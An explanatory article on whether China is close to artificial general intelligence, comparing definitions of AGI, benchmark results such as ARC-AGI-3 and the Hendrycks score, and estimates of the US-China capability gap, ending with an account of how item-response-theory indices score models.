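# Is China close to artificial general intelligence? How analysts judge the gap

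## What the question asks

As of December 2026, no AI system built in China is generally accepted as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The Chinese models that outsiders can test trail the best American ones by months. Qian wrote in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay from late 2026, that China is "always months behind" on benchmarks of general ability. CAISI (2026), a US government testing centre, estimated the lag at about eight months in May, and Ahmed (2026) warned at the end of November, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, that it might reach nine.

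Some assessments put the two countries closer together. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) covered in April, said the performance gap "has effectively closed". *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, gave a difference of around 3 percent in October. Both measure the gap in scores, while Qian and CAISI measure it in time, and the same two models can look level on one measure and far apart on the other. Matching American models would not by itself mean that China had AGI.

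### Terms

A model is a program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data rather than from hand-written rules. Training adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Most of the models in this debate are large language models, which learn mainly from text and now also write software and carry out multi-step tasks.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A model can lose that status without getting any worse, because better ones are released. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, had fallen well down one widely used ranking by September because American companies had released newer models.

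An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with the hardware can run and alter it. A closed model runs only on servers that the developer controls or licenses. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), written for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, found that most Chinese laboratories publish their weights. But Alibaba sells access to its Qwen3-Max without publishing the weights, and the American companies OpenAI and Google publish the weights of scaled-down models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates how far open models trail closed ones, and readers can easily mistake this for an estimate of how far China trails the United States.

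A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. CAISI explains its method by comparing models to students and tasks to exam questions. Some benchmarks are public, so the questions may have been in a model's training data. Others are held out, meaning that their owners keep the questions private.

AGI has no agreed test. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes the American goal as systems that match or exceed human performance across most cognitive tasks. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) describes AGI in nearly the same words and calls it a theoretical point. Other definitions are more or less demanding, mostly because they differ over which tasks count and which people the machine has to match.

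### The companies, the state and the evaluators

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it) and Google (Gemini). It also lists xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia as developing their own models.

The Chinese side is more crowded, and five companies come up most often.

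- DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Its R1 model shook stock markets around the world in January 2025, and it previewed a successor, V4, in April 2026.
- Moonshot AI is a Beijing start-up whose Kimi K3 took Silicon Valley by surprise in July 2026.
- Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University. It makes the GLM series and released GLM-5.3 in August 2026.
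- Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models. By Luong's account developers had built more than 100,000 derivatives of them by March 2026.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao and makes Seedance, a video generator that alarmed Hollywood early in 2026.

Gul calls DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai minor players beside the large technology groups, and says Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and others also have their own model families. Even Meituan, a food-delivery business, builds large models, and released LongCat 2.0 in June 2026. These companies compete with one another as fiercely as they do with American companies. So an analyst's trend line for "the Chinese frontier" connects the best models of different firms at different dates, and any single firm may not have all the strengths the line suggests.

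Their aims differ as well. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate between a believer and a sceptic, considers three questions that can have different answers: whether China's policymakers are committed to AGI, whether its laboratories think it feasible soon, and whether investors are putting serious money into it. According to Brookings, AGI is a less common theme among Chinese companies than among American ones, though DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng and Alibaba's chief executive Eddie Wu are exceptions. The Wire China reported in September 2025 that China's top leaders had not made AGI a national target and that most influential policy advisers doubted it was imminent.

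Others see much more unity. A joint congressional report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November, treats Chinese models as technology developed under the authority of the Communist Party. It finds that giving away open-weight models is a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and state capital, and its annexes cover state support for developers and Zhipu's connection with the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force. These findings are a serious objection to treating China's laboratories as ordinary private firms, but a government can direct and fund rival companies without merging them. "China", then, means several competing companies plus a state that steers and funds them to a disputed degree. A single national AGI programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, is a policy that American commissions and think tanks have urged on Washington. Who is in charge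 hardly affects how today's models are measured, but it matters a good deal for judging what might be happening out of sight, because a state could in principle pool the chips and researchers that the companies now compete for.

Three organisations supply much of the independent measurement. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Qian says some in the field consider this the most reliable single measure of AI progress. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests, some of them on private questions. CAISI belongs to one of the two competing governments, and The Decoder suspects it of a political agenda in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the Commerce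 Secretary in August that the centre had lost two heads since April and had no permanent one. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported on the institute's study of Chinese open-weight models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* drew on both CAISI's and UK AISI's work in its August coverage of Moonshot's model, so there is at least some check on either one.

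### Two distances

Asking whether China is "close" to AGI conflates two quantities. Capability lag is the time it takes the best Chinese systems to match a level of measured ability that the best American systems have reached. Distance to AGI is how far a system falls short of a stated definition of AGI. News coverage often confuses the two, usually by treating "catching up" with the United States as if it meant "nearly there" on AGI.

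Some invented numbers show why that is a mistake. Suppose the best American model scores 70 on a scale of ability, the best Chinese model scores 62, and the top score in each country rises by one point a month. The top American score reached 62 eight months ago, so China's lag is eight months. Suppose also that AGI, by one definition, begins at 100.

| Case | Best US model | Best Chinese model | AGI begins at | Capability lag | Chinese distance to AGI |
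|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 | 62 | 100 | 8 months | 38 points |
| Stricter definition of AGI | 70 | 62 | 200 | 8 months | 138 points |
| A Chinese model draws level tomorrow | 70 | 70 | 100 | about zero | 30 points |
| 25 months later, same pace | 95 | 87 | 100 | 8 months | 13 points |

In the third case, China has caught up with the United States, but nobody is near AGI. In the last, China is as far behind the United States as before but has covered about two-thirds of its remaining distance to AGI. Readers therefore can't judge how close China is to AGI from a report that its lag has shrunk from ten months to five unless they also know where the American frontier stands and how fast it is moving.

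The table simplifies real cases. Progress may not be steady, and a definition of AGI may include abilities that no existing scale measures, which would leave the fourth column blank. Some people also expect the two distances to interact. If AI systems begin doing the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), whoever starts first could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* describes this as the reasoning behind much American talk of a race, and adds that China, on current assessments, is not close to recursive self-improvement.

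### The usual inference and what it assumes

Most analysts who conclude that China lacks AGI rely, openly or not, on a short argument:

1. The best known AI systems anywhere are not AGI.
2. The best Chinese systems trail those systems.
3. So China does not have AGI.

The argument is about whether China has AGI now. Whether it will have AGI soon is a separate question that requires a forecast of the pace of progress. The argument also depends on its first premise more than it seems to. If the definition of AGI is loose enough for the best American model to qualify, China's lag no longer shows that it lacks AGI. An eight-month lag would then mean that China will reach AGI in about eight months if the pace holds, or that it already has if the American model met the definition long enough ago.

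Even with both premises granted for the systems that people have tested, the step to "China" as a whole needs three assumptions:

1. The tests track general ability.
2. The models that Chinese companies publish are close to the best that anyone in China has.
3. China is not reaching AGI by a different route, one that tests of language models would miss.

Evidence about China's position, whether a test score, a chip count or an official's speech, matters to the conclusion only to the extent that it supports or weakens one of the two premises or one of these assumptions.

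Tests can mislead in either direction. Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared models on public and private questions and found that America's lead was larger on the private ones. *China is having another AI moment* (Hindustan Times) reports his view that Chinese laboratories appear to teach to the test, perhaps unintentionally. In DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026), Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, made a similar comparison with schools when discussing models trained on other models' outputs. Errors of this kind make Chinese systems look better than they are, so correcting them strengthens the conclusion. The conclusion would be at risk if Chinese systems had an ability that matters for AGI and that the benchmarks leave out. Qian reports that this worry is widespread in the United States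 and attributes it more to fear of losing than to evidence. The benchmarks also cover a limited range of work. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measures a single field, and even CAISI's broader set covers only cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. "Most cognitive work" includes much more, such as running a project or learning a job over several months.

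CAISI's comparison covers only publicly released systems, so it can't directly show how strong unpublished models are. Chinese companies that publish their weights and compete for users have good reason to release a strong model soon after they have it, which gives some support to the assumption that little is missing. But Gul points out that Chinese releases often come as a surprise, and finds Meituan the most curious case, because its LongCat 2.0 reached the top three on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, by the end of the month in which it was released. Outsiders evidently don't fully know which Chinese companies can build what. Still, with the invented numbers above, a hidden Chinese AGI would have to be 38 points above the best published Chinese model, which is more than three years of progress at the assumed pace. A secret lead of a few months is much easier to believe, and it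 would not change the conclusion.

Some Chinese scientists raise the possibility of a different route. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examines their doubts that large language models can ever reach human capabilities, and how China is dealing with the shortcomings they see. Some Chinese researchers believe that combining AI with robotics is a better way to general intelligence than improving models alone, according to The Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, and the latest five-year plan makes "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving vehicles, a target industry. A system on this path might do badly in a written exam and still be making progress toward AGI. But if the doubters are right, American language models are also further from AGI than their scores suggest, which strengthens the first premise of the usual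 inference. Doubts about one method are also not evidence that another works. To overturn the assumption, someone would have to point to a Chinese system of another kind that already does general cognitive work, not just a target in a five-year plan.

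## Definitions of AGI and what today's best systems score

The usual inference starts from the premise that the best known AI systems are not AGI, which is true under some definitions and false under others. This premise became actively disputed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and both its president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI was here. The AGI Society noted in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither named a definition or a test.

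The term "AGI" has been vague from the start. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems usable in almost any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, a coauthor of the DeepMind paper, coined the term again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, unaware of Gubrud's work. The book used it to mean the ability to learn to solve problems the system didn't know about when it was created. Some modern criteria still measure how much of what people do a system can already do, while others measure how well it learns, and a system can score high on one standard and low on the other.

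### A score from human psychometrics

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten broad domains, each worth 10 points, and a score of 100 means AGI. The domains come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over a century by studying which test results rise and fall together.

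| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Spelling through to long documents | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Problems that habit and training can't solve | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
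| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling fluently, without inventing | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each worth a set number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth four points, deduction and theory of mind (working out what others know or believe) two each, and planning and adaptation one each. GPT-5 scored seven out of ten, with full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, an old clinical test in which a person sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told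 only whether each choice was right.

The framework specifies tasks and gives examples, and anyone can grade a model against it by hand. Training a model on the questions is a harder way to raise its score, because graders can rephrase them or use a newer test. However, two graders may reach different totals, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that readers will have to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

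The zeros for long-term storage matter most. A grader tests this by telling the model something in one session and asking about it in a later one. The question might be about the ending of a novel draft from the day before, or a balance sheet format the office agreed on that week. Neither model retained an appreciable amount.

A system that earned full marks in the other nine domains but zero in long-term memory storage would score 9 × 10 + 0 = 90 percent, which sounds like nine-tenths of an educated adult. On a three-month job, though, it would start every morning with no memory of the client's preferences or of why the team dropped last week's plan. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same 90 percent case to warn that the total can mislead, and they recommend publishing the whole profile of domain scores beside it. Developers partly get around the problem by feeding the model long records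 at the start of each session. The paper calls such workarounds "capability contortions" because they use a strong working memory to make up for missing storage. They require a lot of computing power and fail on tasks that build up weeks of context.

One reply to the paper keeps the ten scores and changes the averaging. It starts from a family of averages:

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p)

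Here each s is a domain score between 0 and 1. At p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average, in which a strength fully offsets a weakness of the same size. Lower values of p penalize uneven scores more. GPT-5's scores give 57 percent at p = 1 and 49 percent at p = ½. At p = 0, defined as a limit, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is zero if any score is zero. Averaging over every p from −1 to 1 gives a "coherence-adjusted" score of about 24 percent for GPT-5 and 7 percent for GPT-4.

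The 24 percent comes from the same test results as the 57 percent, so it isn't evidence that GPT-5 is weaker than the original paper found. It is lower because it assumes that strengths in some domains only partly make up for weaknesses in others. Over half the range of p, a zero in one domain pulls the average down to nearly zero, and the same method would give the 90 percent system with no long-term storage less than 40 percent. That is too harsh if notes and search tools can replace memory, but about right if long projects fail without real learning. The stricter average is probably closer to the truth than the plain one for a definition of AGI that covers most cognitive work, because people learn much of that work over months on the job.

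The 57 percent score is too old to represent the state of the art in late 2026. In August 2026, several model generations later, the project site that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and no Chinese models. Someone could grade a Chinese model now, but two features of the test could lower its score. The examples are specific to English, and three points are for English usage alone, so a model trained mainly for Chinese users might lose points for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. A text-only model would also lose the 20 points for sight and hearing, however well it reasons.

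The threshold is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. A score of 100 means mastery of every domain tested, and the paper makes clear that a college degree would not be enough. The paper gives no human scores to show how many people would reach 100.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

Burnell and colleagues object that existing proposals, including the Hendrycks score, leave out parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their own framework builds on Levels of AGI, a 2023 Google DeepMind paper that rated systems by how capable and how general they are. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman in capability but has almost no generality. Levels of AGI described stages on the way to general intelligence but left open how to measure a system's distance from the human level, and their 2026 paper proposes a way to measure it.

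It names ten faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning and inhibition, problem solving, and social cognition. The list overlaps with the psychometric one, but it has separate headings for attention, metacognition and social cognition, and none for mathematics or general knowledge.

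Evaluators then measure the system in three stages. First, they give it many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and an independent party should audit them. They should also vary in format, because quirks of a format can raise or lower scores. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including instructions and access to tools. DeepMind proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, the evaluators calculate what percentage of these people the system beats in each faculty.

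The paper sets neither a single AGI score nor a single threshold. A system below the human median on even one faculty probably struggles with some real work. A system above the median on all ten faculties matches at least half the people sampled on each. One at the 99th percentile on all ten matches nearly everyone in the sample, though according to the paper that result would need further scrutiny before it could support any conclusion.

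The middle standard is harder to meet than it seems, because few people are above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. Human abilities tend to be positively correlated, so the true share is higher, but even if every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5 and scores followed a bell curve, it would be about one in eleven. An AI that just cleared the median on all ten would have more even abilities than most of the people it was compared with, but it would still be less able in any one field than a specialist.

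The framework has not yet been used to rate any real system, and the paper profiles only three hypothetical ones. Burnell and colleagues consider today's benchmarks insufficient, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, and are working with academics on private replacements. Until those exist, analysts can't apply the framework, the most careful of the published procedures, to American or Chinese models.

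### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over Astra

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that runs a series of AI benchmarks, defines AGI in terms of learning, as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*, published in March 2026, tests systems on abstract, turn-based games that come with no instructions. The player has to explore, guess the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan a way to win. The games use no language and require no outside knowledge beyond basic notions that all people share, so training on large amounts of internet text should give a model little advantage.

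The score measures how efficiently a player learns as well as whether it finishes. To set a human baseline, the foundation first had about 500 members of the public play, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is somewhat demanding because it excludes those who gave up, although humans collectively solved every game.

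ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores that depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and determines what it retains between moves. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every company, a model keeps only the notes it writes down, and Astra scored 62.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting. On the Provider Adapter harness, the system also keeps its hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories using OpenAI's own methods. With this harness, Astra scored 99.9 percent at lower cost and used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

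OpenAI led with the higher score, and its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, listed ARC-AGI-3 among the benchmarks the model had saturated. News reports then compared Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made this mistake. It also notes that with reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7 percent on the adapter, 34 points above its best result on the Standard harness. A fair comparison uses the Standard harness for both models, where scores rose eightfold, from 7.8 percent for Sol, released in July, to 62.7 percent for Astra, released in September.

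The dispute over harnesses began before Astra. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that Sol had done badly because of the setup. It cited a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, while Sol solved all six once it could retain its reasoning and compress its history. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that official scores use one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. By September, the foundation had decided to report both figures, each with a label.

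The Standard harness is the better guide to which company's model is ahead, because every model is tested under the same conditions. The adapter is arguably the better guide to how close a working product is to human performance, because it lets the model keep its reasoning between moves, as people do. Burnell and colleagues also recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, since outsiders often can't separate the model from the rest. They concede that a person with a calculator would then count as more intelligent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported a harsher view, that Astra's records rest on heavy prompt optimisation. That goes beyond the foundation's description of the adapter, which says it retains reasoning, compresses context and has no instructions tuned to particular games.

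ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI even with a score of 99.9 percent. It had said at the benchmark's launch that saturating it would not prove a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules, a closed set of moves and definite goals, which the world outside them mostly lacks. The foundation does expect a future AGI to be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. That makes success there a necessary condition for AGI but leaves open what else AGI needs. By that standard, Astra's 62.7 percent on the Standard harness was too low.

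"As efficiently as a human" also leaves open which resource to count. Astra was more efficient than people in its use of actions, but a full run cost between about $17,000 and $50,000, depending on the settings, while the human players cost roughly $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses. In Musser's Scientific American article, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness argues that a truly intelligent system would learn and reason better than a person despite being more compact and having read far less. Astra doesn't meet that standard, however few moves it needs in a game, because it was trained on vastly more text than any person reads.

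Other companies soon caught up. In late November, ARC Prize's *Results* showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 percent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. The highest Chinese score was 5.81, by an October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. These scores may not be directly comparable, because the table doesn't give the harness for each row and, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, a result may come from either harness.

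The benchmark also shows how much the choice of definition matters. ARC Prize defines intelligence as almost entirely the kind of learning its puzzles test. Hendrycks and colleagues count those puzzles under on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 already had seven of ten points, so a perfect score in that category would have raised its AGI score only from 57 to 60.

### Work, profit and the official American definition

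OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The definition suits investors and governments, who care about what AI will do to output and jobs. But it is hard to apply because nobody has a representative sample of all economically valuable work, and "outperform" could refer to quality, speed or price.

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) noted in October that Astra's puzzle scores did not address this standard, and that OpenAI had reported no result for Astra on GDPval, its own benchmark of professional tasks. OpenAI's published scores are uneven. The AGI Society lists 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of problems in research-level mathematics, a field where very few people work. It lists lower scores of 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, 59.3 percent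 on the professional assignments of Agents' Last Exam, and 41.4 percent on AutomationBench.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, improved on these scores. By the company's account in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), it scored 6.2 points above its predecessor on an internal successor to GDPval. Without the predecessor's score, that gain doesn't show how close the model is to outperforming people. A test on real spreadsheets and reports is more informative because it measures the reliability an employer needs. The model answered 62.5 percent of the questions correctly on all five attempts, so it failed at least once on more than a third of them.

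Another, cruder standard is economic. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a press report that OpenAI and Microsoft treated AGI as an AI able to generate $100 billion in profit. They reject this standard because the iPhone earns billions without being intelligent. They use a separate term, Replacement AI, for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Much of what people fear or hope for from AGI would come from Replacement AI, which could arrive well after a machine passes every cognitive test.

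The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, set a higher bar than any of these. According to Luong, its 2024 annual report described AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans across all cognitive domains and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second requirement is much harder to meet than the first, since a machine could equal a competent adult in every field and still lose to the best chemist at chemistry. Most researchers would call an AI that beats the best people at everything superintelligence, so a member of Congress who asks whether China is close to AGI in the commission's sense is asking about something much further off than AGI as the Hendrycks paper defines it. The commission's definition also makes the first premise easy to defend, because it requires only one cognitive task at which the best person still beats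 the best AI.

### Chinese terms and tests

Chinese documents use the term 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence"), which translators render as either "general AI" or "AGI". Luong argues that "AGI" is misleading. In official Chinese use, the term covers AI with broad abilities across fields, without equating those abilities with human intelligence. The goals associated with it are developmental, such as raising manufacturing productivity and building models suited to particular industries.

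A Chinese ministry could therefore sincerely announce progress in "general AI" without claiming anything that an American laboratory would recognise as AGI. The official term sets no human-level threshold that a system could fall short of, and a translated headline can make an ordinary industrial policy look like a bid for human-level machines. But DeepSeek's founder does talk about AGI in something like the American sense, so it would also be a mistake to assume that every Chinese use of the term refers to factory software.

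China also has a research criterion stricter than the official one. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence has proposed the Tong Test, which requires a system to act in a real or simulated physical setting and interact with others there. A chatbot answering written questions can't show either ability. The test reflects the view that general intelligence needs a body and a society to act in.

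Some older Western proposals take the same view. The AGI Society lists the Coffee Test, which asks a machine to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee, and a test in which a robot attends university as a student. The Hendrycks score deliberately excludes physical skill in order to measure the mind separately from the quality of its sensors and limbs. Under an embodied criterion, analysts would have to compare robots to judge which country is nearer to AGI, because the number of months by which Chinese language models trail American ones would be weak evidence.

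### Who claims that AGI has arrived

The boldest claims about AGI in 2026 were also the least clearly defined. At Astra's launch on 3 September, according to Live Science, Brockman suggested that people looking back in a couple of years might date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In an interview he went further and said he personally thought "we're there". Huang made his statement afterwards. Both men lead companies that benefit if people believe AGI has arrived. They could still be right, but neither claim can be checked without a criterion for AGI.

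On 22 November, Elon Musk declared that superintelligence, a level beyond AGI, had arrived. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) notes that Musk named no model and gave no specific evidence. Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher and long-standing critic of such claims, replied that no car can yet drive itself in all conditions, whereas most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. Both men can be right about the facts they cite, because Musk is looking at mathematics and LeCun at the physical world.

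Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice-president at Google, uses a definition under which AGI arrived several years ago. He told Musser that AGI came with language. He reasons that predicting the next word in any text takes so much knowledge of the world that a model that does it well can attempt an open-ended range of tasks it was never trained for. He and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were already general, though not very good. Generality and skill are separate scales in this view, as they are in Levels of AGI, and a system needs only generality to count as AGI.

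His definition has a consequence for the China question that was mostly left out of the September argument. If the language models of 2023 were AGI, then so is every capable language model since, and China and several other countries have had AGI for about as long as they have had good chatbots. Whether China is "close" is then a much less interesting question, because the answer doesn't distinguish China from those other countries.

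Those who deny that AGI has arrived want more than breadth. Bach asks for efficient learning. Goertzel, whose book was the first to have the term as its title, has been using Astra and told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. His standard is hard to apply as a test, because an AI that matched him at everything he does would be AGI by the Hendrycks definition. Gary Marcus, another prominent critic and a co-author of the Hendrycks paper, answered Huang with a list of ten very different tasks that he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. The AGI Society reports that success at eight or more would count as strong evidence of generality. One strength of the list is that Marcus and Brundage set the pass mark before Huang made his claim.

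One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a November review by Ethan Mollick, who had early access to Anthropic's model, falls between the two camps. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do with a computer, and acknowledges that this excludes the physical world, dealing with people and most actual jobs. Fable 5.2 wrote six working games for a small keyboard from a single prompt. Asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues of a sales newsletter. Mollick's verdict on whether the model is AGI is "almost". He says it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, though its failures are no longer simple errors and have become harder to describe. The review is one experienced user's impression, not a controlled test, but it does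 apply a stated definition to a named system.

The AGI Society also holds that abilities spread across several systems don't add up to one system that has them all. Days after the Astra claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, which a stronger internal model had generated. The society counts that as evidence about OpenAI's progress, not about Astra. The same reasoning applies to the separate strengths of rival Chinese firms.

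The first premise held through 2026 under definitions that require human-level ability in all areas, but by a smaller margin than a year before. It looks weakest for work at a computer, where the best American systems can fairly be described as almost human-level.

| Criterion | Threshold for AGI | Latest best score | Has a Chinese model been scored? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 100% over ten domains | GPT-5, 57% (2025) | None on the project site in August 2026 |
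| Coherence-adjusted version of that score | 100%, with a penalty for unevenness | GPT-5, about 24% | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | No single line; percentiles of a human sample on ten faculties | Hypothetical systems only | No |
| ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-3 | None; success is necessary but not proof | Astra, 62.7% (Standard harness); GPT-6.2, 100% (harness not given) | Yes: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 5.81% |
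| OpenAI's charter | Outperforms humans at most economically valuable work | No overall score | No overall score for any model |
| US-China commission, in Luong | Human level in all cognitive domains, and above the best minds at every task | No score | No |
| Computer tasks, in One Useful Thing | As good as most experts at most of them | Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" | No; a verdict on one American model |
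| Language as general ability, in Musser | Open-ended tasks without specific training | Met by 2023, on Agüera y Arcas's account | No score; capable Chinese language models would qualify |
| Official Chinese "general AI", in Luong | No human threshold | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Tong Test | Embodied and social ability | No single headline score | Unclear |

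## How the gap becomes months or percentages

Nearly everyone who measured the best Chinese and American AI systems in 2026 found that the Chinese ones trailed, but published estimates of the gap ranged from 3 percent to ten months. These figures contradict each other less than they seem to, because analysts use different tests and calculate the gap from the scores in different ways.

### How an index works

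Models rarely take the same set of tests, so their raw scores are hard to compare. A model that gets 40 percent on research mathematics may be more capable than one that gets 75 percent on a school exam. Psychologists had the same problem with candidates who answered different exam questions. Their solution, item response theory, underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its simplest form, one equation gives the probability p that a model completes a task:

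p = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ (theta) is the model's ability, δ (delta) is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of succeeding. The chance rises to 73 percent with one more unit of ability and 88 percent with two, and falls to 27 percent with one unit less.

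Nobody can observe ability or difficulty directly, so software estimates them by finding the values that best predict all the recorded scores. Models that took several tests make it possible to place those tests on the same scale. Suppose model A scored 88 percent on an easy test and 50 percent on a hard one. Its ability is two units above the easy test's difficulty and equal to the hard test's, so the hard test is two units harder. Model B took only the easy test and scored 73 percent, which puts it one unit above that test. Model C took only the hard test and scored 38 percent, which puts it half a unit below that test and therefore one and a half units above the easy one. C is more capable than B, even though its score is about half as high.

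The real index also has a slope for each benchmark, which describes how sharply scores rise with ability. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) gives an example from Anthropic, which uses its own version of the method. On Anthropic's scale, a model with an ability of just under 130 should get half the questions right on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Based on its ability score, the company's Claude 3 Opus should get slightly less than half right, and it got 50.4 percent.

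The equation uses only the difference between θ and δ. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged, so the scale's zero point is arbitrary. In the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has exactly 130 points and GPT-5 has exactly 150, with no margin of error, so they evidently anchor the scale. Like degrees Celsius, points on such a scale can be subtracted but not meaningfully divided. Moonshot's Kimi K3, at 157.3, is about 5 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, at 162.5. Calling that "3 percent behind" would be a mistake, because by the same arithmetic GPT-4, from March 2023, is only 22 percent behind Fable 5.

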